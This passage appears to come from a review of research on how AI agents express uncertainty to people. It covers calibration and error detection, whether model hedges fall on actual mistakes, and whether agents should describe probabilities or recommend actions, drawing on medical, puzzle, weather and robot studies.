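In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) directly compared levels of detail. They asked 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and showed everyone the same answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. People could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

One group was shown no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The last group saw the text with doubtful words shaded red, and could adjust how doubtful a word had to be before it was shaded.

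| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The word-level group agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group that saw no uncertainty (73.0% against 67.4% overall), but accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. The extra agreement didn't help because, as the table shows, people who saw shaded words accepted about six percentage points more of the right answers and about six points more of the wrong ones than people who saw no uncertainty.

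These gains and losses cancelled out because half the AI's answers were wrong. If the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same with an AI that was right 80% of the time, people's accuracy would be about 76% with no uncertainty shown and 79% with shaded words. Accuracy would rise because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that shaded words increase agreement is borderline, since the researchers compared many outcomes and this difference only just reached significance.

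Shaded words may have reassured people because most of the text was unshaded. The shading was also based on word probability, which depends on how predictable the wording is rather than whether the claim is true. A false medical claim can consist entirely of predictable words.

The calculation of each word's figure can make it look more certain still. When a word consists of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of their probabilities and convert the result back:

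uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability).

Suppose the word "uncertainty" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99%. The chance of producing the whole word is their product, about 45%, so one might call it 55% uncertain. The averaging formula gives 24%. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they contain more tokens, but it also gives less weight to one doubtful token among several safe ones.

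The step-level diagram had a different effect. It didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, against 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, against 34%. The searches they did make were better targeted, as they searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. (The paper's separate click rates for right and wrong answers don't fit its overall rate, so the exact figures may be unreliable.)

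Fewer and better-aimed checks didn't save people time or help them catch more errors. The groups took about the same time, and the step-level group still accepted half of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarized all the key information, but all of that information came from the same model that had written the wrong answers.

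The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of how uncertainty was displayed and estimated. It used a bar, a diagram of arguments and a page of red words, and the figures for words came from token probabilities while the others came from asking the model how sure it was. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level needs its own method and display in practice, which is reasonable. Still, the diagram discouraged checking, and a plain list of steps with a percentage beside each might not have.

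#### Doubt about one kind of answer

An agent's errors can also be concentrated in one kind of answer, as the faulty robot's were in its "safe" reports. Papantonis and Belle told some people that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a lower income but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. The next table shows how often people switched to the model's answer when they were unsure and the model was confident in a different one.

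| Information given | Switched to "less than $100,000" | Switched to "more than $100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 60% | 57% |
| Confidence and accuracy for each kind of prediction | 89% | 41% |

People seem to have used the extra information sensibly. But there were too few disagreements for a meaningful test, and overall accuracy was no better than with confidence alone.

### What is causing the doubt?

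An agent can be unsure because a sensor is faulty, because it lacks some input, or because its evidence conflicts. Each cause can produce the same percentage but may call for a different response. The examples below are invented for the town search.

| Source of doubt | Example | What the person might do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | "My camera often misses gunmen." | Discount the camera in every building, or have it repaired |
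| Missing input | "Traffic noise stopped me from hearing anything." | Ask the robot to listen again |
| Conflicting evidence | "My camera shows nobody, but I heard hostile voices." | Wear the gear in this building |
| Unfamiliar case | "I have never scanned a building like this." | Use their own knowledge of such buildings |

Suppose the robot reports "safe" with 80% confidence because it has no sound from inside. If traffic drowned out the voices, ten more seconds of listening will give it a usable reading. With the time losses and the microphone from the earlier example, the person loses 37.6 seconds on average if the robot listens again and they act on the result, compared with 60 if they put on the gear straight away. If the microphone is broken, they lose 70 seconds, because they wait ten seconds for the robot to listen again and then have to wear the gear anyway.

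If the two causes are equally common and the robot doesn't name the cause, the person's best policy is to ask it to listen again every time, which gives an average of 53.8 seconds per building. If the robot names the cause, the person can ask only when listening again will help, and the average falls to 48.8 seconds. Naming the cause therefore saves an average of five seconds per building, although the robot's confidence is 80% either way. It would save no time if the person couldn't ask the robot to listen again.

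#### Uncertain measurements

In an experiment reported in *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), participants decided whether to accept or reject wines with the help of a system that predicted a quality score from chemical measurements, some of them uncertain. The basic explanation showed how many points each measurement added to or subtracted from the score. Another version also showed how uncertain each contribution was.

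The method carries the error in a measurement through to the score. If each extra percentage point of alcohol adds 1.6 points and the reading could be off by one percentage point, alcohol's contribution is uncertain by ±1.6 points. If another contribution is uncertain by ±1.0 and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by

√(1.6² + 1.0²) ≈ ±1.9 points.

The result is less than the sum, 2.6, because independent errors sometimes cancel out. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed beforehand noticed that the displayed figures didn't add up and needed an explanation.

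In the main experiment, with 131 people in the analysis, showing the uncertainty of each contribution made people about 20% slower (18.3 seconds per wine compared with 15.3). They made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 with the basic explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. Their trust in the system didn't change significantly either.

This roughly fits the microphone example. People could accept or reject a wine but couldn't measure the alcohol again, so knowing that alcohol was the problem was of little use to them. The explanation was precise but left open how to use it, and in the interviews the same kind of information led people in opposite directions. One person focused on the worst case and felt surer about rejecting a wine, while another accepted a borderline wine because its score might be above the cut-off. A third thought the system had scored one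 property too low, so she added the whole margin of error to its score.

Wang, Zhang and Lim also tried a version that shifted weight from uncertain measurements to more reliable ones. People trusted it more and made 13.9 correct decisions out of 15. The text of the paper calls this a significant improvement on the basic explanation, but its summary of results doesn't. However, the researchers kept the system accurate for every wine, so anything that brought people closer to its scores was likely to help. The experiment doesn't show whether this version would help people notice a bad prediction.

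#### Robots that may need something else first

Naming the cause of an agent's uncertainty could also help people maintain or direct a robot, which the confidence percentage in the study of military students did not do. But researchers often test whether such messages help people predict what a robot will do, rather than whether they help people do their own task better.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study teams of simulated robots that act independently, each seeing only what is nearby. A team's records may not show which of two robots finished its task first, so it can be unclear whether one task was necessary for the other. Their software uses "must" for conditions that the records show are necessary and "may" for those that remain uncertain. In one explanation, task A must be complete before two robots can do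 task C, and task B *may* need to be.

In a search-and-rescue scenario, 21 people answered questions about when the robots would do a task, why they hadn't done it and what they would do next. They answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with a simpler kind, and the differences were very large. They didn't take longer to answer, and they rated these explanations higher on every scale.

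Much of the benefit may have come from other differences between the new and simpler explanations, rather than from stating uncertainty. The simpler explanations were made separately for each robot and then merged, so they left out how the robots worked together and could include irrelevant conditions. In the largest search-and-rescue example, which the researchers used to test the software rather than the participants, the simpler method listed 54 conditions and the new one listed 11. Keeping the new explanations and removing only the uncertain conditions would have better isolated the effect of stating uncertainty.

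Participants in the experiment didn't have to direct the robots or rescue anyone. Predicting that a team won't start task C until A is done should help an operator who can send another robot to do A, but the study didn't measure this. The method can also fail. In the largest warehouse example, the robots acted so independently that all 153 conditions in the explanation were marked "may", so an operator would have no idea which to deal with first.

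## Whether the warnings fall on the right cases

The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment helped partly because half the answers were wrong. To help when an agent is usually right, warnings have to fall mainly on its mistakes, and they may not do so even when the agent's stated confidence is accurate on average.

### Calibration and error detection

Suppose three robots each report on ten buildings, and each is right about six of them.

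| Robot | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% every time | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% for five reports (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 99% for the six right reports, 90% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Reports are grouped by stated confidence, and each group's gap is the difference between its average confidence and the share of its reports that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

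AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures error detection as the chance that a randomly chosen right report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robot B's six right and four wrong reports form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right report has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

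Robot A is based on an example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). Like the earlier robot that was 80% confident in every "safe" report, it is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which reports to doubt. Someone who checked only robot B's 40% reports would find three of its four errors. Robot C is badly calibrated, and a newcomer would probably trust all its reports, but a teammate who had learned to check its 90% reports would catch every error.

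A designer with records of robot C's past reports could fix its calibration by relabelling its two figures. Relabelling cannot help robot A, which gives right and wrong reports the same figure. The faulty robot in the military study was more like robot C. Its figures in the published mission had an AUROC of 1, even though none of the reports it made with 63% confidence was right.

Real systems rarely come close to that. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for language models answering factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at about 0.95.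 If people checked the doubtful answers instead, they would check all those right answers unnecessarily.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily bring better error detection. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Error detection generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on research tasks that involved browsing the web, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The trend on customer-service tasks is less certain because there were only 26 of them.

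### A puzzle with hidden pieces

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much it matters which cases get a warning. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person and an AI rebuild a pattern of four blocks. Only the person sees the pattern, and only the AI sees the 24 pieces, many of which look alike. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece", the AI may have to choose between a clockwise spiral and a counter-clockwise one. The person can't see which piece the AI places, and the AI's reply often just repeats the instruction.

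The researchers recruited 210 people online and randomly assigned them to five conditions, each with 41 to 43 people. Participants read a recorded conversation up to one of the AI's replies and took the role of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely it was that the AI had placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose to accept the move, ask the AI to change it, ask for an explanation, or give a more specific instruction. The recorded AI was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and about 36% of its moves in the study were right.

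| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Reliance discrimination | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | +0.7 points | 85.5 |
| Default message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | +21.5 points | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on actual errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | +37.3 points | 58.5 |
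| Default message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | +34.8 points | 83.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | +10.0 points | 56.6 |

With the default message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description added about five words to a message of about 31, and it let people compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they wanted. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, without making the AI sound less confident.

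For the third condition, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw these hedges made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board. The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves further than the description alone did, but the difference was only just significant (p = .049).

A response counts as good here if it accepts a right move or challenges a wrong one. Because most moves were wrong, someone who challenged every move would have responded well 64% of the time. The averages imply about 42% good responses with the default message, 56% with the description, 67% with well-placed hedges and 68% with the board.

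#### When the model chose where to hedge

Hedges based on the correct answers are useful for an experiment, but a real agent would have to decide for itself when to hedge. The fifth condition tested this using probabilities from GPT-4.1. In a separate request, the researchers had asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They measured how widely it spread its belief using entropy,

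H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of piece i. Entropy is zero when one piece has all the probability. The researchers added a hedge whenever it exceeded 1.34, which is roughly its value when a model divides its belief equally among four pieces.

Of the 42 moves hedged in this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often. The next table shows how often people accepted each kind of move with and without these hedges.

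| Type of move | Description only | Description and the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, left unhedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, left unhedged | 69% | 72% |

The hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 38 points and of wrong moves by only 16. People had judged the hedged right moves very well from the description alone, so the hedges overrode good evidence. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose slightly, perhaps because people took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

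That rise may just be noise, since acceptance of unhedged errors was lower when the hedges marked only real mistakes (37%) than with the description alone (51%). People who saw accurate warnings may have become more careful in general.

The comparison with the description alone is also weaker than the table suggests. The model's own hedges lowered reliance discrimination by about 11 points, but this difference was not significant (p = .14), and neither was any other difference in acceptance between the two conditions. The 27-point difference between well-placed hedges and the model's own hedges was significant. The data therefore show that placement matters, but only suggest that badly placed hedges are worse than none.

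Badly placed hedges would probably do more harm with a better agent. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have responded well to about 58% of moves with the model's own hedges and 71% with the description alone. These figures are rough, because people would probably accept more advice from a better agent.

#### Limits of the study

Participants judged recordings, so their choices didn't affect what happened next. In a live puzzle, people might waste a few seconds by challenging a correct move, and they might notice an error they had accepted when the next piece doesn't fit. Participants also hadn't written the instructions, although they could see the target pattern.

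The description always matched the piece on the board. A model that mistook a counter-clockwise spiral for a clockwise one would probably describe it wrongly too, and the person would have no reason to object. This is a real risk with GPT-4.1, since its accuracy rose from 53% to 66% when the researchers replaced the pictures of the pieces with written descriptions.

The study may also underestimate how useful the model's own hedges are. It used only the first two puzzles of each session, and on those moves the model's stated belief detected errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Over a larger set of 554 moves, its AUROC was 0.65. A model with a better signal might help people more, but no group in the study was given one.

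### What the model's doubt missed

Poelitz and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence figure from GPT-4.1 for those 554 moves, of which 53% were right.

| Source of the figure | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the piece number in the model's reply | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same probabilities after rescaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Beliefs requested separately | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

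The raw probabilities were far too confident. Rescaling them brought the average confidence down to the model's actual accuracy but produced no significant differences in AUROC, the measure of error detection. A designer who looked only at ECE would think rescaling had solved the problem, even though it would not help a person decide which moves to question.

Two further tests help explain why the model's uncertainty poorly predicted its errors. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 made more mistakes and spread probability over more pieces. But when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces to the options, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step while entropy hardly rose. The model often shifted probability from the right piece to a look-alike instead of dividing it between them. With pictures, the most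 probable piece changed in 38% of cases, and in 79% of those the new one was a look-alike.

An entropy-based hedge would therefore appear when the person says "place the next piece", but often not when the model confuses two similar spirals. This seems backwards, because people can often notice that their own instruction was vague but can't see that the AI's board contains a near-copy of the piece they want.

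Newer models were only somewhat better at detecting their own errors. With pictures, entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5. If the models had hedged whenever entropy was at or above its median, they would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 46% of right ones.

The models could also ask a question instead of placing a piece, but they seldom did.

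| Model | Asked for clarification, with pictures | With written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked less often than GPT-5. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the recorded AI, GPT-4.1, had made a mistake and 11% of those where it had been right (p = .02). With written descriptions, the difference was small and not significant. Because the mistakes were GPT-4.1's, they are only a rough sign of when GPT-5 needed to ask.

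### When confidence is too high or too low

Error detection helps people decide which claims to doubt, but calibration also matters because people often take a stated percentage at face value. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

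After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized the problem. In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback during practice. The table gives the results for the 30 photos that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy | Adopted its advice, after a warning and feedback | Gain in accuracy, after a warning and feedback |
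|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Either error removed about 40% of the benefit of the AI's help. If the three versions ranked the photos in the same order, they had the same AUROC, so a constant ten-point shift was enough to cause this loss.

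An ideal decision maker who knew about the shift would correct for it. In the second experiment, about three-quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem, but their accuracy hardly improved. Participants told that the AI was underconfident should have followed it more, but adoption rose only from 40% to 45%, which was not a significant change. Those warned about overconfidence overcorrected, and adoption fell to 46%, well below the level for the calibrated AI.

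Li and colleagues found that the warnings also reduced trust in the AI's predictions, although those were as accurate as before. People may have assumed that an AI with inaccurate confidence figures also made poor predictions. The message gave the direction of the error in the figures but not its size, and its example used a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. Telling people to subtract ten points might have worked better. The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so comparisons between the experiments are less secure than comparisons within each one.

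### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

Even a fairly good confidence signal is useless if the answer doesn't convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities inside three language models with the judgements of people who saw only the text. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In one set of experiments, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations.

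| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but the explanations gave readers little help in telling them apart. Readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

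The other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The benefit might be larger with a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, because users could learn that the phrases were informative.

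However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across those experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' income study, knowing which answers to doubt didn't help people who couldn't come up with better ones.

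### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

A model's hedges could also be useful if it used each phrase consistently, even if people used the phrase differently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times. If two of ten new answers contradicted the sentence, the model's confidence in it was 80%. For each phrase, such as "I think", they then averaged the model's confidence across the sentences containing it.

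These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across sets. For GPT-5, the average from one part of a set differed from the confidence of sentences in another part of the same set by 11 percentage points, and from the confidence of sentences in different sets by 26 points. Someone who learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in history questions could therefore be misled by it in medical questions.

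Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, the presence of a hedge seems more informative than the choice of phrase.

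This method compares hedges with the consistency of the model's answers, not with their correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as fully confident, so the method would rate an unhedged answer as faithful even though the reader needed a hedge. Look-alike puzzle pieces could produce such errors, because a model whose belief has shifted to the wrong spiral may well choose it again.

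Yona and colleagues argue that models may never separate all their errors from their right answers, but that they could at least express the uncertainty they have. They call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. Expressing uncertainty is a reasonable aim, but the limit they propose is a conjecture. Published scores show that current methods detect errors imperfectly, but they don't rule out better methods.

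Researchers have begun to train models for faithful hedging. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, have a model attach a confidence figure to each sentence and reward it when the figure is close to the model's consistency over repeated answers. Smaller parts of the reward depend on whether the answers are right and whether confidence matches accuracy. The model also predicts how faithful its figures will be, and among the more faithful responses, those with better predictions get extra weight:

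weight = 1 + [1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²].

A response whose figures were faithful for 90% of its sentences gets a weight of 2 if the model predicted 90%, and 1.75 if it predicted 40%. Another model then turns the figures into hedges that suit the reader and the task.

Liu and colleagues report that the method matched confidence to consistency better than earlier methods across ten tasks without lowering accuracy, and that it improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred its hedges to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average. But the evaluators judged qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, so their preferences don't show that the hedges would help people catch more errors.

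## Describing the uncertainty or recommending an action

Even when an agent warns a person about the right case, the person still has to work out what to do. If people fail at that step, the agent can recommend an action. It also has other options, each of which leaves a different part of the decision to the person.

| Option | Example in the town search | What the person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
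| Describe | "There is a 20% chance of danger." | The cost of each mistake, and the decision |
| Recommend an action | "Wear the gear." | Willingness to do it |
| Do both | "There is a 20% chance of danger, so wear the gear." | A judgement when the two seem to conflict |
| Give a rule | "Leave the gear off only when I am at least 90% sure of safety." | A check of each report against the rule |
| Ask | "Would you rather lose a minute than take a 20% risk of injury?" | The answer |

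Researchers call an explanation descriptive if it informs the person's own decision, and prescriptive if it steers them towards a particular choice.

### Advice that repeats the verdict

The two-sensor robot of 2016 already gave advice about the gear, and people who worked with it did no better than those who got only a report of "safe" or "dangerous". The robot's only errors were calling dangerous buildings safe. Adding "you can leave the gear off" to its "safe" reports would not have helped either, because the instruction adds no information about whether the report is right. If 20% of the buildings that the robot calls safe are dangerous, then so are 20% of the buildings where it tells people to leave the gear off.

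Advice can improve on the verdict if the agent bases it on its belief and the consequences of each action. "This building is probably safe, but wear the gear" is good advice when the chance of danger is 20% and the action threshold is 10%. In the earlier microphone example, a robot that reasoned this way would recommend gear only after a reading of hostile talk. A teammate who followed its advice would lose an average of 27.6 seconds per building, the same as someone who heard the microphone readings and used them perfectly.

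But the robot also needs an accurate value for how much an injury matters. The next table uses the same example, in which an injury is actually as bad as a 600-second delay, and varies the value the robot uses.

| Cost of injury assumed by the robot | Its advice after calling a building "safe" | Average loss for someone who obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | Never wear gear | 120 seconds |
| 600 seconds | Wear gear after hostile talk | 27.6 seconds |
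| 3,000 seconds | Always wear gear | 60 seconds |

The robot has the same evidence in all three rows, and its probabilities are correct. If it stated the probability instead of recommending an action, its teammate could apply the true cost without the designer having to know it.

### Salting the roads

*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) compared probabilities directly with advice. In three experiments, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 120 simulated winter nights. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Participants learned the actual temperature after each decision, and their pay depended on how well they did.

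Some participants saw only a forecast of the overnight low. Others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, a recommendation, or both. People who saw uncertainty estimates salted the roads more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. People who got a recommendation without an uncertainty estimate did no better than those with the plain forecast, and adding a recommendation to the estimate brought no further improvement.

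This is surprising, because obeying advice is easier than interpreting a probability. One possible reason is that good advice about unlikely dangers often looks wrong afterwards. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and an unsalted freeze costs $5,000. When the chance of a freeze is 25%, the manager should salt, because not salting has an expected cost of $1,250. But three out of four such nights stay above freezing, so the advice will seem wrong most of the time to someone who was told only to salt. Someone who saw the 25% forecast would expect most of these nights to stay above freezing.

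LeClerc and Joslyn's other results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Acknowledging the uncertainty increased people's trust in the forecast. When forecast errors grew, people became reluctant to take precautions, but less so if they saw uncertainty estimates.

### Giving people a rule

With a rule for acting on the agent's confidence, the agent supplies the probability and the designer weighs the consequences of each action in advance. The person can still depart from the rule in unusual cases. In the published mission of the military study, a single confidence cut-off would have separated the robot's errors from its correct reports, yet few people made every decision correctly. A stated rule might have helped those who saw confidence figures, but none of the robot experiments gave people one.

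Road treatment shows why one rule may not suit everyone. Slides by the Met Office (2018), the UK's national weather service, give two examples. In Norfolk, the forecast minimum road temperature was 3°C, which suggests doing nothing, but there was a 10% chance of freezing, so the slides suggest being ready. In Herefordshire, a forecast of 0.5°C seemed to call for treatment, although the estimated chance of freezing was 0%. The slides then ask at what probability people should act, and define risk as

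Pr(hazard) × Pr(loss | hazard).

The forecast supplies the first factor, while the second depends on the place and time. Suppose a steep, busy road and a quiet lane each have a 10% chance of ice. If ice forms, the chance that it causes a crash is 20% on the busy road and 1% on the lane. The overall chance of a crash caused by ice is then 2% on the busy road and 0.1% on the lane. A single cut-off low enough to protect the busy road would waste salt on the lane, and the local road manager is more likely than the forecaster to know how dangerous ice is on each road.

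### Displays in a missile game

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compares the two kinds of explanation most directly. Its 180 participants defended cities in a video game by shooting down missiles. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. Participants played without help, with an aiming agent that made the right decision 80% of the time, with a visual explanation, and with both the agent and the explanation.

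Six groups of 30 people each saw a different explanation. The explanations covered three levels of information: what the agent was doing, why, and what it would do next. At each level, the researchers classed one explanation as descriptive and the other as prescriptive. The table shows how performance changed when people had the explanation but no aiming agent, compared with playing without help. Recall is the share of threatening missiles that people hit, and precision is the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles.

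| Display | Level | Researchers' label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangles on threats, green shapes on the rest | What | Prescriptive | −1 point | −1 point |
| Numbers showing each missile's priority | What | Descriptive | +4 | +5 |
| Squares that are larger and more solid on higher-priority threats | Why | Prescriptive | +7 | +1 |
| The missiles' paths | Why | Descriptive | +3 | +5 |
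| The agent's planned route between targets | Next | Prescriptive | −9 | −1 |
| A graph of the team's performance | Next | Descriptive | 0 | +2 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that people performed better with descriptive explanations. They state the opposite in one sentence of their discussion, but that sentence conflicts with their abstract and conclusion. Recall was worst with the planned route, which came closest to telling people what to do next. This counts against recommending an action.

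The general conclusion, however, depends on how one classifies the displays. The paper calls the priority numbers descriptive, yet describes them as "indicating which missiles the user should target". It calls the triangles prescriptive, although they only mark what the agent identifies as a threat. With the original labels, the descriptive displays raised recall by 2.3 points on average and the prescriptive ones lowered it by 1.0. If one swaps those two labels, both kinds raise recall by 0.7 points on average, and the gap in precision between them shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.3.

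None of the displays showed how sure the agent was, so the study provides little evidence about describing *uncertainty*. The better evidence for description comes from the display of missile paths, which let people see for themselves whether a missile was heading for a city. This display improved precision significantly more than the triangles or the planned route did. But the squares, which steered people towards particular missiles, produced the largest rise in recall.

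### Arrows, a heatmap or both

In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) tested advice and probabilities in a search task. Nineteen people in augmented-reality headsets walked through a grid of 45 virtual boxes, looking for four hidden mines to defuse. A simulated drone flew ahead with a sensor that missed 1% of mines and raised a false alarm at 10% of empty boxes.

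One round used arrows to show the person where to go and a pin to mark the next box to defuse. Another used a heatmap that coloured each box by the drone's estimate of the chance that it held a mine. A third round combined the two.

If each box is equally likely to hold a mine at the start, the odds for any one box are 4 to 41. A detection by the drone multiplies those odds by 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9, which raises the probability of a mine to about 49%. A second detection, if its errors are independent of the first, raises it to about 91%. An arrow looks the same at either probability. The heatmap can show the difference, although its logarithmic colour scale separated low probabilities more clearly than high ones.

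| | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Moves that matched the advice | 83% | – | 78% |

People finished significantly faster with both the arrows and the heatmap than with the heatmap alone. They also made each move significantly faster with arrows than with the heatmap. Following the arrows more closely was associated with fewer moves when people had only arrows (r = −.49), but not when they also had the heatmap (r = −.11). Tabrez and colleagues suggest that the extra information made it safer to depart from the advice.

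That is plausible, but people always used the combined display last, after practising with each part, so some of its advantage may have come from experience. A round ended once every mine had been defused or set off, and the researchers' objective measures did not include the number set off, so a faster round was not necessarily safer. The study also had no scored round without guidance.

The arrows were also confusing when the drone's estimates changed and the route turned back on itself. One participant complained that "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind". An agent that updates its belief will sometimes have to reverse its advice, and a person who can't see the belief may mistake a sensible correction for a malfunction.

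#### Why the results differ

In the road-salting task, someone who knew the chance of ice and the two costs needed only one comparison to decide whether to salt. Participants also had 120 nights of feedback to learn how to make that comparison. In the mine search, someone who knew the probability for every box still had to plan a route among 45 of them. The drone's software could plan the route, so the arrows saved people work that the salting task didn't involve. In the missile game, a line pointing at a city needed hardly any interpretation.

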